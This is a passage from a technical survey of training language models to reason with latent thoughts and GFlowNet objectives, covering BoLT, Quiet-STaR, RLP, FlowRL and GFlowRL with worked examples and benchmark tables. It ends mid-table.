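GPT-4o-mini is far stronger than TinyLlama, so part of the gain over raw text must come from imitating a model that is better at math. The paraphrases are a fairer comparison because GPT-4o-mini also wrote them, in about the same quantity. Pairing each thought with the text it explains added 3 points on MATH and 13 on GSM8K compared with pairing the same thoughts with random text.

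### BoLT

A student that copies a teacher's thoughts depends on having a good teacher. BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts) is an EM procedure in which the model writes its own. It begins with a model trained on a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then repeats four steps:

1. For each chunk, the model reads the chunk and writes $K$ candidate thoughts, usually four.
2. The program computes each candidate's importance weight. A thought gets a high weight if it is natural to write before seeing the chunk and makes the chunk probable, and a low one if the proposal writes it too readily.
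3. The program draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. A model trains on the text with the selected thoughts, in both orders, and becomes the thought-writer for the next round.

With a single candidate, the weights have no effect because there is no alternative to select. In the earlier grapes example, the proposal generates the sound rationale A 80% of the time and the flawed rationale B otherwise. B has the larger weight, so it is usually selected when the candidates include both. The chance of selecting A falls from 0.80 with one candidate to 0.70 with two, 0.60 with four and 0.54 with eight, approaching the posterior value of 0.47. As $K$ grows, the proportions of A and B among the candidates approach the proposal's probabilities, which the weights correct for exactly. Ruan and colleagues use a known result that the ELBO of the selected thoughts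 is at least as high as the multi-sample bound, which rises with $K$. Step 4 also trains the proposal on the selected thoughts, so it starts the next round closer to the posterior.

These weights made rationales shrink to nothing in reweighted wake-sleep, and BoLT doesn't correct them for length. BoLT's thoughts did not shrink, however. Its bootstrapped data contained about 2.4 tokens of thought per token of text, compared with 2.3 in GPT-4o-mini's data.

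The main test used a fixed set of 1.92 billion FineMath tokens, after a warm start on another 240 million tokens with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. Every round retrained TinyLlama from its original state, so gains between rounds could come only from better thoughts. The ELBO on held-out documents rose through all four rounds. MATH accuracy rose through the third round when the model was prompted with worked examples, and through the fourth when it was first fine-tuned on MATH problems. The BoLT models also beat models trained on raw text alone, both when the amount of text was equal and when the amount of computation was equal. In a separate test of the first round, MATH accuracy rose with each increase in $K$ from one to eight.

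A second experiment continued training one model on a series of new text collections. Using the newest model to write the thoughts worked better than reusing an earlier one, and the advantage grew over the rounds. This is good evidence that the thoughts get better, at least for a small model on mathematical text. When the models trained on the fixed text, their GSM8K accuracy with worked examples in the prompt fell over the rounds. It still stayed above that of the raw-text models, and the decline disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics weakened the model's ability to handle ordinary language, and the BoLT models did become worse at predicting general web text.

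Inserted thoughts can help with general text too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch on 200 million tokens of general web text. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote up to 32 thoughts for each document. They estimate that a model trained on raw text alone would need 1.80 times as much text to predict new web pages equally well. The corresponding factor for rephrasing each document 32 times was 1.48. The test pages contained no thoughts, so the benefit did not depend on thinking before each prediction. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier work found no improvement in loss from latent thoughts on mathematical web text (the likelihood gains above compare each BoLT round with the previous one). Their method uses no importance weights and relies on a generator much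 larger than the student.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) is simpler still. It appends an imagined expert's analysis to the end of each document and trains models on the result, including from scratch. Because this commentary comes after the document, it cannot help the model predict the document during training, unlike a latent thought, which comes before the text it explains.

### Rewarding thoughts for predicting the next words

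A year before BoLT, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to extend STaR to ordinary text. The model writes a short thought after every token of a document, without seeing what follows. Each thought's reward is the log-probability that the model then gives to the next few real tokens, minus the average over other thoughts at the same place. Training makes thoughts with a positive reward more probable and ignores the rest. Because unfamiliar thoughts disrupt predictions at first, a small added network learns how to weight the prediction made after a thought against the one made without it.

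Quiet-STaR samples thoughts from the prior and maximizes a one-sample lower bound. The simplest form of JEPO does the same for answers. In BoLT, the model that generates thoughts is conditioned on the passage they have to explain, which makes useful thoughts easier to find.

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on mathematical web pages. Without training on the test tasks, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on C4, a broader collection of web text, gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Thinking hardly improved prediction of the average token. It helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a page about magnesium nitride, a thought containing the reaction equation helped the model predict that the compound is made by heating the metal.

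Writing a thought for every token wastes compute because few tokens need one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages until it can predict the next token without writing thoughts. Other successors to Quiet-STaR still write thoughts, but at fewer positions in the text.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, select tokens that are hard for a small model to predict. The model being trained reasons at length before predicting each one, and gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and used 4,428 competition problems with solutions, so the experiment was narrower than the title suggests. On the hardest tokens, accuracy after reasoning rose from 1.4% to 23.8%, but the original model got 20.4% by answering immediately, so the gain from thinking was about 3 points. The trained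 model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, reaching 58.3% compared with 52.7%.

### An information-gain reward

An exact-match reward gives no credit to a thought that raises the right token's probability from 5% to 30% if the model then names another token. RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training), from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewards the improvement itself:

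$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log \bar{p}(y \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is the next token, and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts $y$ without using a thought. In this example the reward is $\log(0.30/0.05) \approx 1.8$ if the copy also gives the token a probability of 5%. A thought that makes the token less probable gets a negative reward.

RLP's "information gain" reward compares each thought with not thinking, but this comparison does not affect which thoughts training favors. RLP samples several thoughts for each token and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The no-thought term $\log \bar{p}(y \mid x)$ is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Each thought is therefore scored by the token's log-likelihood after that thought, relative to the other thoughts, much as in Quiet-STaR. Developers can still use the comparison to see whether thinking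 helps.

RLP's largest reported gain was on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a checkpoint taken after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, using documents totaling 250 million tokens. The resulting model's average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks was 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the version that completed 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the RLP model led by only 68.1% to 65.3%, so later training would have supplied most of the initial gain anyway. That gain probably came from drawing out what the model already knew, since RLP rewarded the prediction of only one token per document.

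Generating thoughts takes extra computation, so a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave RLP and ordinary training about the same amount. RLP scored 43.4% after training on 170 million tokens of reasoning data, while ordinary training scored 38.0% after 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many. RLP also beat the exact-match method when both rewarded the same number of tokens, scoring 46.0% against 36.7% on mathematics and 38.8% against 34.4% on science.

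### Predicting whole sentences

Which token comes next often depends on the author's choice of words. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model considers which words usually follow "we can go over some". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model predict a whole sentence instead of a single token, either the next sentence or a missing one in the middle of a passage. Another language model checks whether the prediction means the same as the real text, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

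Li and colleagues first taught Qwen3-4B-Base to follow instructions, then trained it this way on filtered web text and some curated mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the AIME24 mathematics competition. After further reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the advantage on AIME24 narrowed to 2.3 points (29.9% against 27.6%).

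*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) combines inserted thoughts with rewards. A 120-billion-parameter model first adds thoughts to web text, and the student learns to imitate them. The student then writes its own thoughts and continuations, and the large model judges whether each continuation matches the original well enough. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on five mathematics and science benchmarks. All versions went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

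| Training before the final stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Raw text | 16.5 |
| Text with the large model's thoughts | 34.8 |
| The same, then rewards for the student's own thoughts | 38.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and the rewards added 3.6 points. Qwen3-8B-Base, which was much better at these tasks to begin with, gained almost nothing. Its average across the five scores rose from 59.0% to 59.5% after both of these stages, without the final stage.

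### When the target is text that people wrote

Training on ordinary text makes far more data available, because nobody has to write questions or check answers. The text doesn't have to be about reasoning either. Training on academic papers with RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 34.2% to 41.7%, close to the 43.4% it reached with curated reasoning data.

But a question set with an answer key rewards thoughts that lead to correct answers, while ordinary text rewards thoughts that lead to whatever the author wrote. Suppose an advertisement for a supplement continues with the claim that it cures arthritis in two weeks. With invented numbers, and assuming that no other thought leads to this sentence, the posterior might look like this:

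| Thought | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement removes inflammation, so the joints heal | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| The seller wants customers and will promise a cure | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| No supplement is known to cure arthritis | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The plain fact about arthritis gets almost no posterior probability, because it makes the claim improbable. The thought about the seller is true and predicts the claim best, but the false thought gets more probability because it is more natural in the middle of a sales pitch. A model more inclined to think about authors' motives would reverse that order. Either way, the best explanation of a false statement is a reason somebody would make it, or another falsehood that supports it. Better sampling cannot change this, since these are the exact posterior probabilities.

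The instructions to the thought-writing model can further encourage it to justify false claims. Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for "the reasoning traces underlying each claim", which invites an argument for the claim even when it is false. Ordinary pretraining also teaches a model to predict false text, but doesn't require it to write supporting reasons in its own voice. Latent thought models later answer questions by writing the same kind of thoughts. In their ethics statement, Zelikman and colleagues warn that nothing in Quiet-STaR prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it helps the model predict text.

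The experiments provide little evidence of how serious this problem is. Much of the training text was mathematics, where most statements are true and a derivation is usually the best explanation. The benchmarks were mostly mathematics and science questions, which would not show whether a model habitually argues for whatever claims a page contains.

One remedy is to stop using the human text as the target when it is bad. In a separate experiment without thoughts, Tan and colleagues had a strong model compare the original continuation of a document with alternatives, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model toward the preferred one. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 21.5% to 27.7%. However, they instructed their factuality judge to assume that the human continuation is accurate. If a page contains false claims, the judge could penalize a true statement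 for contradicting them. Developers could instead mark which sentences are claims and which are established facts, an approach discussed later, but this requires a way to tell them apart.

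## GFlowNet fine-tuning: sampling rationales in proportion to their probability

Rejection sampling and TRICE rely on the model writing a successful rationale by chance, and variational methods train a proposal whose samples need importance weights. In 2023, Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model with a loss that is zero for every possible rationale only when the model samples exactly from the posterior. This makes the model a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a type of sampler introduced in 2021. Early uses of GFlowNets included proposing varied candidates in scientific searches, such as new biological sequences.

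### Sampling in proportion to a score

A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time, in this case a text one token at a time. A score function $R$ gives every finished text a positive number, and training aims for

$$q(z) = \frac{R(z)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z'} R(z').$$

In GFlowNet fine-tuning, a text with twice the score should appear twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring text, and its objective does not require the model to keep producing the second-best one.

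Hu and colleagues set the score to the prior times the likelihood, $R(z) = p(z, y \mid x)$, under a frozen language model. The target is then the posterior, and $Z$ is the marginal likelihood. The language model has to stay frozen because otherwise every change to the sampler would also change its target. For the grapes question, a fully trained GFlowNet would write the sound rationale A 47% of the time and the flawed rationale B 53% of the time, while a model that maximized the score would always write B, whose score is slightly higher.

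A small experiment shows how GFlowNet training differs from reward maximization. Hu and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-J for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it strongly favored some numbers. They then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, giving every valid integer the same reward. The model learned to produce valid integers but still favored the same numbers, because equal rewards don't push it toward the neglected ones. GFlowNet training lowered the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Supervised fine-tuning on uniformly drawn numbers would also have worked, but it requires samples from the target distribution, which are hard to get for rationales.

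### The subtrajectory balance loss

The condition $q(z) = R(z)/Z$ contains the unknown $Z$, which cancels when we compare two texts, so the ratio of their probabilities must equal the ratio of their scores. The *subtrajectory balance* loss compares a text with its prefixes in this way. The sampler can stop after any token, so every prefix is also a possible rationale with its own score.

Write $z_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ tokens and $\top$ for the decision to stop. For two openings of lengths $i < j$, the shared tokens cancel, and a correct sampler satisfies

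$$\frac{q(\top \mid z_{1:j})}{q(\top \mid z_{1:i})} \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} q(z_k \mid z_{1:k-1}) = \frac{R(z_{1:j})}{R(z_{1:i})}.$$

The loss divides the left side by the right, squares the logarithm, and adds up the results for all pairs of openings in a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sum_{0 \le i < j \le n} \left( \log \frac{R(z_{1:i}) \left[\prod_{k=i+1}^{j} q(z_k \mid z_{1:k-1})\right] q(\top \mid z_{1:j})}{R(z_{1:j})\; q(\top \mid z_{1:i})} \right)^2.$$

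Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "This review is …, so it is subjective" for a review that calls a film's storyline deeply moving. With invented scores, assume that there are only three possible rationales: an empty one (0.02), "pure" (0.03) and "pure praise" (0.05). The posterior probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An untrained sampler stops half the time at the start and half the time after "pure", and always stops after "praise". It therefore produces the three rationales with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss for "pure praise" has three terms:

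| Openings compared | Ratio inside the logarithm | Squared logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, "pure" | (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5) = 0.33 | 1.21 |
| "pure", "pure praise" | (0.03 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Empty, "pure praise" | (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.20 | 2.59 |

The total is 4.06. All three ratios are below 1 because the sampler stops too early, and a gradient step makes it less likely to stop at either point. The loss reaches zero when the sampler stops immediately with probability 0.2 and after "pure" with probability 0.375.

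Comparing openings gives the sampler feedback at every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for the whole text. But the language model must score the answer after every opening. Hu and colleagues used short rationales of at most 5 tokens for classifying reviews and 20 for arithmetic.

Most later work uses a simpler loss, *trajectory balance*, which looks only at complete texts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \big( \log Z + \log q(z) - \log R(z) \big)^2.$$

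Here $Z$ is back, and the developer has to learn it with an extra network or estimate it. The usual estimate of $\log Z$ is the average of $\log R(z) - \log q(z)$ over several rationales for the same question. The ratio $R(z)/q(z)$ is the importance weight from earlier sections, so with this estimate the loss measures how much the log weights vary. If the sampler for the grapes question equals the prior, A has a weight of 0.9 and B has 0.5. If it equals the posterior, both weights are 0.19, the marginal likelihood. (C's score of zero would make the logarithm infinite, but a real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero.)

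### Training on rationales from any source

A policy gradient is an average over the model's current attempts, so training on old attempts or another model's attempts, called *off-policy* training, requires a correction. The balance losses allow training on any text without a correction, because a correct sampler has zero loss on every text. In theory, the source of the training texts only has to be able to produce every possible text.

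Hu and colleagues drew rationales from the current sampler, from the same sampler at other temperatures, and from a *replay buffer* of earlier rationales. In the classification experiment, new rationales replaced low-scoring ones in the buffer. Like TRICE's memory, the buffer keeps good rationales available. TRICE's stored rationales have to follow the posterior, but a replay buffer can hold rationales in any proportions because the loss compares the sampler's probability for each text with that text's score.

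The guarantee assumes a sufficiently flexible sampler and training that covers all possible texts. In practice, training covers a tiny fraction of them, so the source of the rationales determines which of the sampler's errors training corrects.

### With or without the answer

The sampler can be conditioned on the question and the answer, $q(z \mid x, y)$, or only on the question, $q(z \mid x)$. Conditioning on both lets it, in principle, match the posterior for every pair. A sampler conditioned only on the question has a single distribution for each question, so it can match the posterior only if the question always comes with the same answer. For example, suppose the story about the hungry cat sometimes ends with a sleepy cat and sometimes with a hungrier one. "She ate a mouse" suits only the first ending, but a sampler conditioned only on the story gives it the same probability for both.

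To fill in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, Hu and colleagues therefore gave the sampler the ending as input. They trained it on 900 stories, using a version of GPT-2 Large already fine-tuned on such stories. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.3 for the original stories.

For questions with one correct answer, they trained the sampler that sees only the question, because the answer isn't available when the model is used. The sampler can still match the posterior on training questions, because the score used in training depends on the answer. On new questions it has to generalize. It writes several rationales, the language model answers after each one, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

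If a question-only sampler matched the posterior for the grapes question perfectly, the frozen model would answer correctly 69% of the time after the sampler's rationales, the same as after one exact round of EM that changes only the prior. Further GFlowNet training would not raise this figure, because the target is fixed. GFlowNet training is only the E-step, and improving further requires an M-step that updates the language model on the sampler's rationales. The updated model then provides the scores for the next E-step. Hu and colleagues ran one round of this procedure, on movie reviews.

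### Early results on movie reviews and arithmetic

The 2023 experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. In the movie-review task, GPT-J classified each sentence as objective or subjective. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on labels | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
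| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning, then an M-step | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning, buffer initially empty | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

GFlowNet fine-tuning was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 labels, but had no advantage with 50. The M-step helped with 10 labels and hurt with 20.

The last row shows how much the result depended on the initial contents of the replay buffer. In the main experiment, the buffer started with rationales that the language model had written in response to an inverted prompt, which asks for reasoning instead of a label. Without them, GFlowNet fine-tuning did no better than supervised fine-tuning, so the method can learn from good rationales supplied to it but doesn't find them by itself.

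The rationales were also closer to paraphrases of the label than to reasoning steps toward it. After training on 50 labels, the most common ones for subjective sentences were that the review was "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience". For objective sentences, the most common was "about a factual event".

The arithmetic task required more reasoning. The model had to add and subtract three or four numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time, so a good rationale split the problem into steps. Problems with five numbers tested generalization. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and a replay buffer that started with 50 demonstrations of correct working. The table gives accuracy in percent.

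| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct working | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning, 50 demonstrations | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning, 10 demonstrations | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning, no demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

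The comparison with PPO is less decisive than it looks, because PPO's reward was poor. Like the GFlowNet, PPO was trained using the probability that the frozen language model gives to the rationale and the answer. PPO found texts with high rewards, but they could be useless. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it repeated the expression without using the calculator. The frozen model gave this text a log score of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct working, which makes the repetition about 11,000 times as probable. Language models often assign high probability to repetition. A reward for correct answers would not have had this flaw, so the experiment doesn't compare GFlowNets with outcome-reward training.

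The GFlowNet did well because it had not matched its target distribution. Hu and colleagues credit its success to matching the whole distribution, which they say makes it robust to a bad reward. But under their own scores, a sampler that matched the target exactly would also write the useless repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working. The most likely reason the GFlowNet didn't do this is the 50 demonstrations, which kept training focused on correct working. PPO learns from its own fresh attempts and has no buffer for demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO on all three lengths.

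Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *GFlowPO*, which uses a GFlowNet to sample prompts instead of rationales. They had planned to score each prompt by its prior probability times the likelihood of the correct answers to a few training examples. That likelihood was only weakly related to test accuracy on most tasks, so they replaced it with the number of correct answers. On six text-classification datasets, the resulting prompts averaged 78.7%, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. Most later work on reasoning also checks the result in some way instead of using a language model's probability for the answer.

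### Flow of Reasoning

*Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied trajectory balance to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. In BlocksWorld, one of its six tasks, the model plans moves to rearrange colored blocks into a required order. A plan scores 100 for reaching the goal, plus a bonus based on the language model's confidence in each move. The target distribution is therefore proportional to this score instead of being the posterior over rationales, although successful plans still get most of the probability.

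Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 problems and tested on problems that need at least six moves. The model wrote 40 plans per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them worked. "Diversity" is the average number of different working plans per solved problem.

| Method | Solved (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 1.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 24.6 | 1.08 |
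| Supervised fine-tuning, then the method of Hu and colleagues | 40.7 | 1.05 |
| Flow of Reasoning | 78.4 | 1.33 |
| Flow of Reasoning without local search | 53.9 | 1.31 |
| Flow of Reasoning without the confidence bonus | 47.1 | 1.21 |
| Flow of Reasoning without either | 30.3 | 1.17 |

Local search takes the best plan in a batch, deletes its last moves, and tries random replacements. Without local search and the confidence bonus, Flow of Reasoning solved fewer problems than the 2023 method. The improvement in accuracy therefore came mostly from better exploration and a more informative score, and less from working with steps instead of tokens. Its diversity, 1.17, was still higher than that of the other methods. Training took 6,833 seconds, about four times as long as PPO.

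One BlocksWorld problem has two equally good plans, which differ only in where a blue block goes temporarily. A GFlowNet should sample these plans with equal probability, and the trained model chose them with probabilities of 0.47 and 0.46, though this is a single example.

Yu and colleagues also compared Flow of Reasoning with STaR on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with exactly one valid proof each. On puzzles about animals, like those used in training, the two methods did about equally well. On puzzles about numbers, Flow of Reasoning answered 63.1% correctly and STaR 50.1%. Fully correct proofs were much rarer, at 28.9% and 24.6% respectively. The score for this task rewarded steps that appear in the correct proof, so Flow of Reasoning needed more than final answers.

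On GSM8K, where the score depended only on success, the method found a correct answer within four samples for 57.4% of the problems, compared with 52.7% for supervised fine-tuning. It also worked on larger models. Llama-3-70B solved 87.7% of the six-move BlocksWorld problems with a diversity of 1.40, and Qwen2.5-72B solved 90.1% with a diversity of 1.46. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B prompted with five examples solved 46.5% with a diversity of 1.11. There was no comparison with reinforcement learning at this size.

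*Proof Flow* (Ho, 2024) applies GFlowNet fine-tuning to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A flawed derivation therefore can't earn a high score just by reaching the right conclusion. Ho presents the work as a proof of concept, with early signs that it helps a model search for proofs.

### Generating and training at the same time

Generating long rationales takes much more time than computing a gradient from them. Ordinary policy-gradient training alternates between the two steps, because each update needs new rationales from the current model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) runs them simultaneously. Some processors continuously generate rationales using slightly outdated copies of the model, while another trains the model on the rationales stored so far.

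Their score combines the original model's probability for an attempt with an outcome reward $r$:

$$R(z) = p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(z)).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $z$ includes the final answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, correct attempts become $e^\beta$ times more probable relative to incorrect ones. For the grapes question with $\beta = 3$, the target would give the right answer 82% of the time. As $\beta$ grows, the target approaches the posterior under a yes-or-no checker. (Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum, a connection that the next section takes up.)

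On GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter model and four processors, the system trained almost 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only baseline with comparable accuracy. It was also 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous version of DPO, another training method, and 1.8% more accurate.

The loss can be used with old attempts, but recent ones still work better. In a summarization task, Bartoldson and colleagues varied how often training used the newest attempts. When it used them 40% of the time, a judging model preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries in 67% of cases. That share was 82% when training used the newest attempts 50% of the time, and 80% at 60%.

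Faster, asynchronous training can also reduce diversity. In another test, GPT-2 learned to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from a second model. The diversity of the prompts, measured as the average distance between them, was 0.65 with ordinary GFlowNet training and between 0.42 and 0.49 with the asynchronous system. With a Llama model, the asynchronous system produced slightly more diverse prompts, at 0.35 compared with 0.32.

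### FlowRL and larger models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, used nearly the same score to train reasoning models on attempts of up to 8,000 tokens. The log-probability of such a long text is a sum of thousands of terms, and the gradients became too large. They therefore divided the log-probabilities by the length of the attempt. If all attempts have length $L$, the loss is then zero when

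$$q(z) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, \exp(L \beta\, r(z)),$$

so the division effectively multiplies $\beta$ by the length. With $\beta = 15$ and thousands of tokens, the target contains practically nothing but correct attempts, in the same proportions as the original model writes them. That is the posterior under a yes-or-no checker. In practice, training lasts a few hundred steps and probably stops well short of this target.

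FlowRL learns $Z$ with an additional small network. On Qwen2.5-32B, it reached an average accuracy of 48.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. PPO did better on two of the six. The GRPO baseline seems weak, since training lowered the model's accuracy on one benchmark, Minerva, from 27.0% to 19.0%. FlowRL's advantage over a well-tuned GRPO run may therefore be smaller than ten points.

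Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the network for $Z$ contributed nothing. When they replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. When the model trains on its own fresh attempts, $\log Z$ multiplies the gradient of their log-probability, which averages to zero. TRICE's control variate relies on the same fact. Dividing by length makes this only approximately true, so a wrong value of $Z$ makes the gradient noisier but hardly changes its average. A wrong value would matter more for stored attempts, where the gradient of the log-probability doesn't average to zero.

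The network did cause instability. In one FlowRL training run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Liu and colleagues went back to estimating $\log Z$ from the group of attempts at each question. They also limited the influence of attempts whose probability is far from its target. Removing this limit lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same six benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes training less stable.

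| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | 75.8 | failed to converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3 | 82.4 | failed to converge | 83.4 |

The GFlowRL experiments, which go up to 235 billion parameters, are by far the largest test of GFlowNet-style training on reasoning. GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO shrinks from 8.4 points on the smallest model to about one point on the largest, where there was also less room for improvement. On the largest model, GFlowRL needed 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO.

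FlowRL's better accuracy in mathematics is unlikely to come from sampling accurately in proportion to a score. In a test on artificial data with three separate peaks, its samples after 500 steps were almost uniform and missed the peaks, with or without the learned $Z$.

Both papers also report greater diversity. A language model rated the variety of each method's solutions from 1 to 5, giving PPO 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. But the ratings in *FlowRL* covered all attempts at AIME competition problems, and its models solved fewer than a quarter of those, so much of the variety may have been among wrong solutions.

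LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, gives a better indication of useful variety, because the papers report both the average accuracy of 16 attempts and the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. A method that finds correct solutions to a wider range of problems should have a larger lead on the second measure. GFlowRL led GRPO by 5.9 points on average accuracy (38.6% against 32.8%) and by 5.7 on the share of problems solved (58.1% against 52.3%). FlowRL's lead over GRPO was also slightly smaller on the second measure, at 4.0 points compared with 4.7. The models became more accurate, but these figures don't show that more varied reasoning was the cause.

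## How these objectives differ from maximizing reward

Outcome-reward training raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a correct answer, and latent-variable training raises its logarithm. The two objectives always rank models the same way on a single question, because a larger probability has a larger logarithm, but they can disagree when averaged over several questions. Suppose a small model can either solve one question 90% of the time and another 10%, or solve each 45% of the time. Expected reward favors the first option (an average of 0.50 against 0.45), and the average logarithm favors the second (−0.80 against −1.20).

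GFlowNet fine-tuning differs more, because it aims for a fixed distribution over rationales even when another distribution would give more correct answers.

### How much each question counts

The rule for the gradient of a logarithm, rearranged, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training on expected accuracy multiplies each question's log-likelihood gradient by the model's success rate on that question. A question the model solves 80% of the time gets 16 times the weight of one it solves 5% of the time. Log-likelihood training removes this factor.

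Zhou and colleagues derive the same weighting from a KL divergence. Hold the current posterior fixed and call it $P^*(z)$. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x))$ is minus the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ over $P^*$, so for the part of the gradient that trains the rationale,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = -\,p(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(z) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

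A step of outcome-reward training moves the model toward its current posterior, as an M-step does, but moves it less on questions the model usually fails. Zhou and colleagues get the same expression for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where all the correct attempts go into one pool. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyze a version that averages over the correct attempts at each question and find that it approximately follows $\log p$, so dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts changes the objective.

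GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) instead subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the factor $p$ by this gives a weight of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 2 at 80% accuracy and 0.23 at 5%, so the easier question still gets about nine times more weight than the harder one. Davis and Recht show that GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

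These weights can mislead, because the gradient they multiply also depends on accuracy. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over successful and failed rationales. Since the average over all rationales is zero, $p\,s_+ + (1-p)\,s_- = 0$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = s_+ = (1-p)(s_+ - s_-).$$

The last two columns below give the resulting multiples of $s_+ - s_-$, the contrast between success and failure.

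| Function raised | Weight on $\nabla \log p$ at 5% | at 80% | Multiple of the contrast at 5% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
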